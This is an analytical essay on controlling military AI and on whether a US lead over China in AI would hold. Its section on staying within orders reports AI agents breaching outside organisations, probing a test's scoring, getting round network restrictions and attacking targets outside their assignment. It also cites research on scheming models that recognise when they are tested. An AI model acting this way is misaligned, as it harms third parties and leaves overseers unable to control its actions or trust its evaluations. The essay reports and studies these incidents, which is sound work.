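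The software misidentified both of the downed aircraft as missiles. It classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, so the missile crew thought they were the target. The electronic system that should have identified the jet as friendly did not work. A British military board of inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide, and that the army trained such crews to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have corrected itself as the jet's flight path changed.

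The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's record in a 2005 report. The board judged that the system had stopped all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles it engaged. But the batteries ran largely automatically, and the board wanted their operators to take a larger part in decisions, with new software, displays and training to make that possible.

The board also noted that real targets were rare. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, and the Patriots engaged nine missiles. Under these conditions, even a very accurate system that mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile would raise about four false alarms alongside nine genuine ones, so almost a third of its alarms would be for friendly aircraft. A crew that had seen the system perform very well in tests full of enemy missiles would have no reason to expect this.

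### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, an American missile hit an elementary school in the city of Minab. The strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon investigated the strike but had not published its report by mid-October. Most of what is known about the findings comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg.

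The Minab school stood on land that was once part of a military compound, and the main American targeting database still listed the site as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* retells Bloomberg's account of how the error went uncorrected. Satellite pictures taken over almost a decade showed new walls, separate entrances and a playground. An analyst noticed some of these changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database. When negotiations with Iran collapsed in February 2026, planners had only days to assess more than 1,000 targets, and they used the Maven Smart System to rank them. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders then reviewed the site, and all remained confident that it was military.

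No published evidence shows that AI chose the school. Palantir, which makes Maven, says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that nothing shows its software was at fault. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites former officials who blame people. But those people may have relied on the software for a check it was not making. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence.

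This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output even when one's job is to question it. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, gives an earlier example in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026). In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. She says that the ship's combat system had labelled the plane as a fighter and that the crew believed the label despite contrary data. The US Navy's inquiry makes the case less clear, because it found that the system had correctly recorded the airliner as climbing while crew members under great stress reported that it was descending towards them. People can therefore trust a machine too much and also ignore it when it is right, even within a few minutes.

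Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that whether AI misidentified the school is too narrow a question, because AI mainly spreads and entrenches existing failures. Minab fits this description well. An outdated database entry may do no harm for years when people consult the database slowly, but it can quickly lead to a strike when a system processes 1,000 targets in a few days.

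The public figures on the software's accuracy are old. Livingstone cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 percent. The software has probably improved since. But these figures measure how well it recognises objects in images, and better recognition would not necessarily have saved the school, because the mistake was in a record.

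### Speed and human review

A military can add human reviewers, but extra reviewers catch few additional errors if they all tend to miss the same ones. Suppose a list of 1,000 targets mistakenly includes ten civilian sites, and each reviewer catches 80 percent of such errors. A single reviewer would miss two of the ten on average. If three reviewers worked independently, the chance that all three missed a given site would be 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or less than 1 percent, and the final list would probably contain no civilian sites. But if all three consulted the same outdated database, they would miss the same sites, and the second and third reviewers would add almost nothing. Something like this seems to have happened at Minab.

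AI speeds up the rest of the targeting process so much that independent review becomes the slowest part. Zee News reports that staff used to spend hours preparing a list of proposed targets, and that Maven helped cut much of this work to minutes. A commander who then insists on several hours of checking gives up most of the time saved.

For targets that don't move, however, having time for an independent check is largely a question of staff. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days of the war, or about 340 a day, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. If each check took two hours, a day's targets would take 680 hours, or 85 people working eight-hour shifts. The US military could easily assign that many people. Instead, the team at Central Command that looks for risks to civilians shrank from ten people to one,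 and nobody on it reviewed the Minab site, the New Indian Express reports. In eight-hour shifts, ten people would have had about 14 minutes for each target, while one person had less than a minute and a half.

More staff can't help when there are only seconds to decide, and wouldn't have lengthened the minute or so that the Patriot crew had. In such cases, people have to control the system beforehand by deciding where it may operate, what it may shoot at and when they will switch it off. This works best for weapons with a narrow task. It would have worked better in 2003 if commanders had told the Patriot batteries to expect thousands of friendly aircraft for every enemy missile.

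The ship episode resembles the cases with fixed targets, because a cargo ship moves slowly and there is no public evidence that an hour's delay would have let it escape. Hegseth's rule that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment" makes more sense for missile defence than for a report about cargo.

### Staying within orders

In the ship and Minab cases, people believed something false, but no machine exceeded its instructions. OpenAI's agents did exceed theirs in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face during a test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.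 METR concluded that the attack's main purpose was apparently to find out how the test was scored.

The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) records that OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. The delay is as worrying as the attack. If a military's agents broke into a rival's network without orders, a similar delay would give the rival a week to decide how to respond before the military knew its agents were responsible.

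At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. In September, an OpenAI agent got round the network restrictions on a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused most other work with its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which the company's agents had probed US government websites.

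OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). This is evidence on both sides. The company found a serious fault before release and gave up a valuable product, which is how testing should work. But one of the world's best-funded AI developers also could not get its flagship model to respect its limits reliably.

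The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra, a model that has reached customers, in a fully simulated network. The institute first switched off the software that normally blocks requests for cyberattacks. In 29.2 percent of runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment. The rate for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3 percent, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the comparison does not support the hope that more capable models will be better at staying within their orders.

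None of these agents controlled a weapon. Most were taking hacking tests, in which the whole task was to get past defences, and the agents' developers had misconfigured some of the tests. A missile defence system that classifies radar tracks can fire at the wrong object, but it cannot decide to look for information on somebody else's computer. The incidents are therefore very weak evidence about the AI in most weapons today. They also do not show how often agents misbehave, because companies disclose the failures but not the number of tasks that went well.

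They are more relevant to the battle-management agents Hegseth wants, which would come from the same companies and probably share many of the same faults. A military cyber unit would also give these agents work much like the tests in which they went wrong. Armed forces rarely publish their software failures, so the lack of similar reports from them is not reassuring.

### Predictability and usefulness

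An agent is useful because it can get around obstacles its operators did not foresee, but the same ability lets it get around restrictions. Suppose a military orders an agent to disable a radar through the enemy's computer network, and the expected route is closed. A rigid program would stop and report this, but a more capable agent might find a second route that runs through a hospital or a neutral country. Its operators want it to find ways around obstacles but never around the limits on its orders, and developers have not yet found a reliable way to achieve both.

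An enemy can learn tight limits and exploit them. If drones always stop after five shots and wait for permission, the enemy can send five cheap decoys and then attack while the drones wait. If they never fire near a civilian vehicle, the enemy will use civilian vehicles. Commanders will therefore want to keep the limits secret, vary them or loosen them, all of which make the drones harder for their own side to predict.

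Enemies can also exploit unintended weaknesses. In a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, eight Marines tried to get past a system trained to detect Marines. In Crootof's retelling, some turned somersaults, some hid under a cardboard box and one acted like a fir tree. The system detected none of them. An enemy who knows how a system fails can also try to make it detect a target that isn't there.

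Testing can cover a narrow system much more fully than an open-ended one. A system whose behaviour depends on 20 yes-or-no conditions can face 1,048,576 combinations. Testing them all would take about two years at one a minute, or much less time in a simulator. An agent that reads messages, writes software and talks to other agents faces situations that no one can list, so testers can only try a sample, which may not resemble what the agent meets in war.

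Good engineering can ease the trade-off between predictability and usefulness. A better sensor, for example, improves both. Crootof claims that smart design can mitigate most of the problems with AI in complex decisions, but this is more convincing for target databases than for agents.

### The case that control is good enough

Advocates of a buildup can point out that the US military already has rules for controlling autonomous weapons. The main one is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers have to test a weapon under realistic conditions and against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask for further instructions.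 Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment. If a weapon's software learns and changes, the weapon needs further testing.

The directive has large gaps. It does not cover cyber operations, where agents have exceeded their orders. It applies only to weapons, so it excludes an analyst's chatbot and most planning software. The rules on autonomous weapons would not have prevented the ship episode, and they probably would not have saved the school in Minab, since people approved that target. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior reviews when there is an urgent military need.

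Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum left the directive in place, and a law passed in 2023 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when it changes the text. But his Barrier Removal Board can waive internal requirements without repealing them. The institutions that carry out such rules have also shrunk. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent testing office to cut its staff by about half, to 46. Crootof adds that the Pentagon dismantled a programme to reduce civilian deaths, which had about 166 staff. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that Democratic senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons also criticised the administration for revoking a national security memorandum on AI. They asked inspectors general to investigate the ship episode and the Minab strike, though the material they released does not independently establish what happened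 in either.

A better argument for going ahead is that people make serious mistakes without AI. In 1993, the United States accused a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. The US Navy followed the ship for weeks, but inspectors who searched it in Saudi Arabia found none on board. Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents in Afghanistan that attributed half of all cases of civilian harm to misidentification. An AI system that made fewer such mistakes would save lives even if it still made some.

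Comparing AI's error rate with people's is right, but the comparison also has to count total harm. If people in a force misidentify 4 percent of targets and strike 100, they make four mistakes. If AI halves that rate but lets the same force strike 300 targets, the force makes six. An advocate could reply that the extra strikes may end the war sooner. That is possible, but it would not show that the system is under control. Mistakes by software can also be more alike than mistakes by people, because every copy of a program may fail in the same way at once.

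One advantage of software is that its makers can correct every copy. After the Minab strike, Palantir gave Maven a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the function told Bloomberg that it had already found some anomalies. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a simpler check suggested by targeting experts, in which software would compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. This might have caught the school. Unlike many of the reviewers, it would also be independent of the military's own database. More AI can therefore make targeting safer when it is used to flag possible errors.

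Researchers have also made progress on making models do as they are told. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained two OpenAI models to consider explicit rules against deception before acting. The rate at which they secretly broke rules or withheld information in tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent for one model and from 8.7 percent to 0.3 percent for the other. But the trained models recognised more often that they were being tested, which may explain part of the improvement. The large incidents at OpenAI happened the following year and involved more capable models.

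Militaries will adapt commercial models to their own data, and training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure computer code, can make it behave badly in unrelated situations. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found that retraining on a few hundred good examples largely reversed this bad behavior. The result is encouraging for faults that someone has noticed, but it doesn't help with faults that first appear in a war.

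In its *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), Anthropic judged the risk that Claude Opus 4 would act on its own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe to be very low, though not negligible. METR reviewed the report and broadly agreed. The incidents of 2026 do not contradict this rating, because they involved later models and none caused a catastrophe. But the rating covers only one model in the uses Anthropic expected, which did not include running a battle. Anthropic has also told the Pentagon that Claude is not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Crootof gives this warning particular weight because military contractors seldom play down what their products can do.

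The evidence supports different conclusions for different systems. Commanders can probably control narrow defensive systems well enough if crews know how often false alarms occur. Targeting software can be controlled if independent people or programs check it, but the United States appears to have removed some of those checks in the Iran war while increasing the number of targets. No one has yet shown that agents acting on their own across networks can be controlled, and the developers' own tests are evidence against it.

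### Results that would settle the premise

The three claims need different tests. To test accuracy, the system should be compared with trained people on the same targets, including camouflaged ones, in bad weather and with some records deliberately out of date. Testers should report how serious the errors are as well as how many, since mistaking one kind of truck for another matters less than mistaking a school for a barracks. They should also use a realistic share of genuine targets, which for an air defence system may mean thousands of friendly aircraft for each missile. If the system did no worse than people under these conditions, and its errors were no more harmful, that would settle the question of accuracy for that task.

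Human oversight is easy to test, and militaries could start immediately. Testers would secretly insert false targets and false intelligence reports into exercises, then count how many the reviewers caught at wartime speed. They could give one group of reviewers the machine's conclusion and another only the evidence. If the group that saw the conclusion caught far fewer errors, automation bias would be cancelling much of the benefit of human review. A high detection rate in a relaxed exercise would prove little, because the crews in 2003 and the planners in 2026 were both short of time.

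Showing that an agent stays within its orders takes far more testing than discovering a breach rate of 29.2 percent, which takes very few trials. If an agent completes *n* independent trials without a breach, testers can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, they need roughly 30,000 trials without a breach. Even that rate may be too high, because a thousand agents that each did ten tasks a day would together commit about one breach a day.

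The trials must also resemble the real job, including tempting shortcuts that the agent isn't permitted to take, and the agent must be unable to tell that it is being tested. Outside evaluators should run the trials on the version the military will use and repeat them after each major update. New commercial models arrive every few months, and Hegseth's target is to field them within 30 days, so a full set of trials would have to be largely automated.

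Operators should also try to stop the agents partway through, including when communications fail and when one agent has passed its work to others. They should measure the time from the first unauthorised act until the last agent stops. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its agents had probably attacked another company. In a crisis between nuclear powers, every agent would have to be stopped before the other side decided how to respond.

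## Whether a technical lead exists, lasts and wins wars

A state with fully obedient AI gains military superiority only if it is ahead of its rival, stays ahead until the lead matters, and turns better technology into success in war. A state with the best laboratories can lose its lead within months, or keep it for years without getting the technology to its troops.

### Who is ahead

Nobody publishes a regular measure of the gap between American and Chinese military AI. The nearest substitute is the gap between open models, which anyone can download and run, and closed ones, which customers can use only through the company that made them. The best closed models are American and the best open ones are mostly Chinese, so this gap is a rough guide to the gap between the countries.

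Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single score. In May 2026 it reported that since January the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points. The number of months depends on how one counts. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 also differ by about 8 points, but OpenAI released them more than eight months apart.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks and on multi-step attacks against simulated company networks. One attack, on a network of about 20 computers, had 32 steps that AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model released in June, did about as well as the best American models of February. On the long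 attacks, it only matched an American model from the previous November. AISI therefore estimated that leading open models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds newer estimates, which are mostly larger.

| Published | Source | What the models did | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | A broad mix of tests | About 3 months |
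| May 2026 | Epoch AI | A broad mix of tests | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Short hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Long simulated attacks | Almost 7 months for the best open model |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The real gap may be larger, because developers can tune their models to do well on published tests. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. But people who run private tests often use Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may run them badly and make the gap look too big. The tests also cover only models that outsiders can use, and both countries may have better ones in their laboratories.

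The hacking results are also limited because AISI's simulated networks had no defenders fighting back. AISI also warned that its estimate did not show whether open models would match the large jump two American models had made in April. A later test suggests they had not yet done so. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers asked a newer Chinese model to exploit flaws in Chrome. The model did better than GLM-5.2 but far worse than the leading American models.

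The American lead in computing power is larger. Pilz and colleagues estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in their database of AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent. Those figures date from early 2025, and the database covered only a minority of such machines.

More computing power does not bring a proportionate lead in models. In Epoch AI's data, the American model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations to train, a figure Epoch labels speculative, and scored 147.4. Less than seven months later, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which scored 148.2 after about 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations, roughly one eighty-sixth as many. But computing power limits how many copies of a model a country can run at once, so an army with five times as much could run five times as many equally good agents.

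Evidence on the Chinese military's use of AI comes mainly from its purchases. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) analysed 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. The 2,090 awards that listed a value totalled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. There were 1,039 awards from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024.

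The sums look tiny beside the Pentagon's, but the study excludes classified contracts, which probably include the most important ones. Small contracts may also be deliberate. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* describes later research that found many such documents set short deadlines so that the army could test ideas quickly and cheaply. A contract also shows only that an army wanted something, not that it works or that soldiers use it.

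There is good evidence that the United States leads in AI models and computing power. It may well lead in military use too, having just used AI to help plan thousands of strikes on Iran, but there isn't enough public data to compare countries fairly.

### How a lead leaks

The cheapest way to catch up is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A developer sends the stronger model a huge number of questions, collects the answers and any visible reasoning, and trains its own model to respond in the same way. The developer doesn't need to know how the stronger model works inside, and it avoids much of the cost of finding out what works. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this through fraudulent accounts.

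In *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, Elbaum (2026) considers distillation a major reason the American lead has shrunk. He cites the Arena leaderboard, where users vote for the better of two answers and the gap between the top American and Chinese models fell from 17 percent in 2023 to 2.7 percent. This measure probably makes the countries look closer than they are, because people can't easily judge from a short answer which model would be better at a day of hacking.

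Elbaum also cites a 2023 Stanford experiment that produced a capable model for $600, compared with $82,000 to train Meta's Llama. That comparison exaggerates the saving, because the Stanford researchers started from a Llama model that Meta had already paid to train. Distillation is also limited to the answers the stronger model gives. American companies block many requests for help with cyberattacks, so there are fewer such answers to copy. This may be why Kimi K3 did badly at exploiting Chrome, and The Decoder also suggests distillation as a possible explanation.

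Capabilities leak faster when companies release models openly. A company can't take back a model it has published, and users can remove the safeguards. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open Chinese model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Criminals and small states can use the same model, so by the time China's army has matched an American capability, many of America's other opponents may have it too.

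Theft can close a technical gap at once. A spy who copies a model's files gets the whole model, including abilities its owner hides from customers. But the thief still needs skilled researchers and a lot of computing power to build the next model, and buying chips helps supply the computing power.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. The restrictions probably slow the spread of AI capabilities to China by making it harder to train the largest models and to run many copies of any model. They do little to prevent distillation, which needs fewer chips. American policy has been inconsistent. In December 2025, Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, while Elbaum describes Congress advancing a bill to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment.

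Sanctions on individual suppliers are harder still. McFaul and colleagues found 1,560 organisations that had won at least one contract. Of the 338 with two or more, which they studied closely, nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership. The United States had not sanctioned the vast majority of these companies, and many also sell civilian products. CSET's *China is using the private sector to advance military AI* quotes a comment that the range of technologies involved shows how little Washington can do to constrain China's military modernisation.

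To delay copying by rivals, Elbaum wants the Pentagon to place staff inside AI companies, learn early what new models can do, and arrange exclusive access to the most important ones before their public release. Rivals can't distil a model they can't access, so each month of exclusive access could add up to a month to the lead. Hegseth's current target gives the Pentagon no such head start, because his 30 days begin when a model is released to the public, which is also when rivals can begin copying it. Under Elbaum's plan, though, a company that holds back its best model loses sales, and a competitor may release a similar one first.

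### Whether AI research could widen the gap

Leaks matter less if AI speeds up the leader's own research. Suppose one country is six months ahead when its AI doubles the speed of its research. By the time its rival reaches the same point six months later, the leader has made a year's worth of progress at the old speed. If the speed had risen tenfold, the leader would have made five years' worth. The gap in ability can therefore grow even if the rival stays six months behind. The leader could also keep its best research model private so that rivals couldn't distil it.

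AI has started to do some of this research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February, though it used its own models to make the ratings. In *Research acceleration*, published the same month, OpenAI said it had a system that could do well-defined research tasks that take a skilled person a few days. But in an independent test, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

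If these systems were already widening the leaders' advantage, open models should be falling further behind. Epoch's general estimate of the gap rose from about three months to four, but this is a small change in a rough number. The hacking estimates of July and October come from different tests, so the difference between them does not show a trend. Mateusz says nobody knows what conditions self-improvement requires or where it would stop, and argues that the longer it takes to achieve, the more likely chance events are to decide which country gets it first.

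The question matters most for the decisive-advantage argument, because a state that hopes to dominate the world needs its lead to grow. A state that wants better drones can use a lead of a few months and then look for another.

### Why invention is not enough

Britain's Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918. The navy was the world's best at battleship warfare, so at first it saw carriers mainly as a source of aircraft to spot targets for battleships. The American and Japanese navies used carriers as floating airfields and changed naval warfare. The political scientist Michael Horowitz uses this example in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) to warn that the United States could repeat Britain's mistake with AI.

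In Horowitz's theory, how fast a military innovation spreads depends on how much money and organisational change it requires. The financial cost includes the price of each unit, and is lower if militaries can use commercial technology. Organisational change means changing what a military sees as its main job, or who has status within it. For example, an air force run by fighter pilots may resist aircraft that need no pilots. The military that is already ahead may find change hardest, since it has the least obvious reason to reorganise.

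Horowitz expected AI to spread quickly and narrow the gaps between armies if they could adapt commercial software. He thought the first country to develop it would keep a larger advantage if the most useful military AI had to come from secret military research, or if computing became too expensive for most countries. He did not predict which country would gain from AI.

Ding and Dafoe (2023), in *Engines of power*, dispute the idea that commercial technology narrows the gaps between militaries. They compare AI with electricity, another general-purpose technology. Such technologies keep improving, have uses almost everywhere and need changes in other technologies before they deliver their full benefit. Ding and Dafoe argue that they strengthen a military over decades, through many small improvements and more productive factories.

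Electricity gave militaries searchlights, telephones, radios and better control of naval guns. People at the time had expected other uses, and a 1911 magazine article described a future in which, by 1950, invisible currents would blow up ammunition stores from afar. The US Navy could have adopted radio in 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers thought it threatened their authority aboard ship. The US Army struggled to keep electricians, whom it paid about $40 a month when private companies paid about $100.

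Ding and Dafoe test their theory by comparing Britain and Russia in the First World War. Britain had a strong civilian electrical industry, and its forces used radio and code-breaking well. Russia imported many essential parts and had few trained electricians. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of Russia's two main armies had only 25 telephones, and the Germans could listen to its marching orders. Germany took about 100,000 prisoners in the battle.

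Russia was poorer than Britain, which might explain the difference without any special role for electricity. Ding and Dafoe therefore also look at submarines. Russia did much better with those, and its best boats were as good as foreign ones, because a small group of specialists could build and crew a few submarines. Electrifying a whole army took skilled people and suppliers throughout the economy. The comparison is clever, but it covers only two countries and two technologies.

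Ding and Dafoe conclude that, with AI, many competent engineers matter more to an army than a few brilliant researchers. Ding has since made a similar case about whole economies in a 2024 book, summarised by Wellisz (2024) in *Tomorrow's Electricity*. He argues that countries rose to power by spreading general-purpose technologies through many industries, not by dominating a few new industries.

Ding and Dafoe estimated that if AI followed electricity's timetable, it might not transform armies until about the 2050s. AI may spread faster than that, because software can reach users without new cables. The Pentagon's chatbot service reached a million people within five months. But Ding and Dafoe do not count buying a single electric generator as adoption. By the same standard, an army has adopted AI when it has changed how it works because of it, so chatbot accounts are weak evidence of adoption.

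The evidence on leaks supports Horowitz's view of models, which spread to rivals within months. It does not settle the dispute about armies, because an army that downloads a model still needs the engineers and habits to use it. China may be building the civilian links that Ding and Dafoe consider essential, since many of its military's AI suppliers are ordinary companies. If so, the American advantage is smaller than the electricity case suggests.

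### What auditors found at the Pentagon

A state's lead in deployed military AI is its lead in the laboratory plus the time its rival's military takes to adopt a new model, minus the time its own military takes. Suppose American companies are six months ahead, the US military takes 60 months to adopt a model and China's takes 48. China would then have the capability in service six months before the United States. If the US military cut its adoption time to 12 months, the United States would be 42 months ahead. These adoption times are invented, but Scharre's estimate that the US military is at least five years behind the frontier is close to the 60 months used here. This is a good argument for Hegseth's emphasis on speed, provided that the systems work when they arrive.

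The Pentagon is adopting some AI tools quickly, although Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, reports that adoption was still below 50 percent in June. It is slower to deliver weapons. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) that the Pentagon still struggles to deliver technology quickly and within budget. Expertise is also scarce across the government. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), officials from several agencies said they had trouble finding specialists to judge what contractors were offering.

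In October 2026, the GAO published a detailed report on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. The Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty covered what appears to be the same report in November and described several of the projects. The US Army wants sensors that let its planned XM30 fighting vehicle spot enemy drones. Special Operations Command is developing a system called CHAOS to make air and sea drones from different manufacturers work together. The Marine Corps is testing AI agents that would advise small units when they lose contact with their commanders.

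Officials on six of the ten projects had identified risks in using their systems in operations, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). This is not necessarily a bad sign, since a team that found no risks may not have looked for any. Three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their systems after deployment, which is more worrying. Four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI.

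Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the office that is supposed to help them had filled only three of its ten posts by February, and that 29 of the 64 measures in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were unfinished in April. A council through which different parts of the military could share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four of those parts told the GAO that they had problems during that time that more cooperation could have eased.

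These are organisational problems of the kind Horowitz describes, and money alone won't solve them. But ten projects can't represent 300, and some of the ten were at an early stage. China has no comparable public auditor, so outsiders know much less about Chinese problems than American ones, and the lack of bad news is not evidence that China's army is doing better.

### What Ukraine shows

In Ukraine, leads in particular weapons have not lasted long. Excalibur, an American artillery shell, steers by satellite signals. Daniel Patt, a researcher at the Hudson Institute, told Congress in 2024 that about 70 percent of the shells hit their targets when Ukraine first used them, but 6 percent did after six weeks of Russian jamming.

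Jamming lost some of its value in turn. Both armies began to fly drones that trail a thin glass fibre, so there is no radio link to jam. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that software that takes over for the last part of the flight could raise a drone's chance of hitting its target from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. But soldiers can still stop drones that need no radio. They have hung nets over many roads, and they shoot drones down with shotguns, ram them with other drones, and confuse their cameras with smoke and decoys. At sea, Russia responded to Ukraine's explosive boats by moving much of its Black Sea fleet to a more distant port.

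This fits Horowitz's expectation that cheap commercial technology spreads quickly. It also fits his point about organisation, since both armies needed drones and units that could learn what had stopped working and change it within weeks. Ukraine made its drone forces a separate branch of the military in 2024, and Russia later set up its own.

Ding and Dafoe's timetable fits the war in Ukraine less well, because drones changed the fighting within two or three years. They could reply that a small attack drone is more like a submarine than like electricity, since it is a single weapon that an army can adopt without changing everything else. If they are right, the larger effects of AI on planning, supply and production are still to come, and it is too early to judge their timetable by this war.

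The war in Ukraine is also an imperfect guide to a conflict between the United States and China. Russia and Ukraine use similar equipment and have had years to copy each other. The outcome of a war over Taiwan might depend on the first few weeks, and if China took six weeks to counter a new American weapon, that could be too late. A short lead is therefore most useful at the start of a war, but to benefit from it, a state has to keep the weapon secret until then or happen to be ahead when the war begins.

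### Whether any lead could be decisive

In the late 1960s, the United States scattered thousands of sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of routes that supplied communist forces in South Vietnam. Computers in Thailand processed the signals and helped direct bombers. The historian Paul Edwards describes the project in *The Closed World* (1996). Vietnamese soldiers learned to fool the sensors with tape recordings of trucks and bags of urine. At one point, the US Air Force claimed to have destroyed more trucks than American officials in the region thought North Vietnam had. Supplies kept moving, and North Vietnam won the war in 1975.

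The limits of superior technology were clearer in Afghanistan, where American technology was very good at destroying forces that gathered in the open but much less useful for deciding who would govern the country. In 2001, American aircraft and their Afghan allies drove the Taliban from power in about two months. The United States had far better weapons and surveillance than the Taliban for the next twenty years, but the Taliban retook Kabul in August 2021.

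That difference limits what we can learn from these wars about a lead in AI. To defend Taiwan, the United States would mainly have to sink ships and shoot down aircraft, the kind of task better technology helps with most. Imposing its will on China would be far harder than anything it failed to do in Vietnam or Afghanistan. Mateusz points out that the United States has a much smaller lead over China than it had over its opponents in those wars. China also has nuclear weapons, which neither North Vietnam nor the Taliban had.

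Advocates of racing can reply that superintelligence would be unlike any earlier advantage. In Vietnam and Afghanistan, American forces often could not tell fighters from civilians and did not understand local politics, and the public at home grew tired of casualties. A superintelligence might help with all three problems by sorting through far more information than any intelligence agency could, predicting how people would react to a policy, and directing machines that patrol in place of soldiers. The failures of human armies would then be poor evidence about what such a system could achieve.

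The reply is reasonable as a claim about what might be possible, and past wars cannot disprove it. But it depends on abilities that no one has demonstrated, and some of the obstacles in those wars had little to do with intelligence. Even a superintelligence's plan for subduing a country of 1.4 billion people might require more killing than Americans would accept. A government willing to accept that much killing would also be dangerous to trust with such a system.

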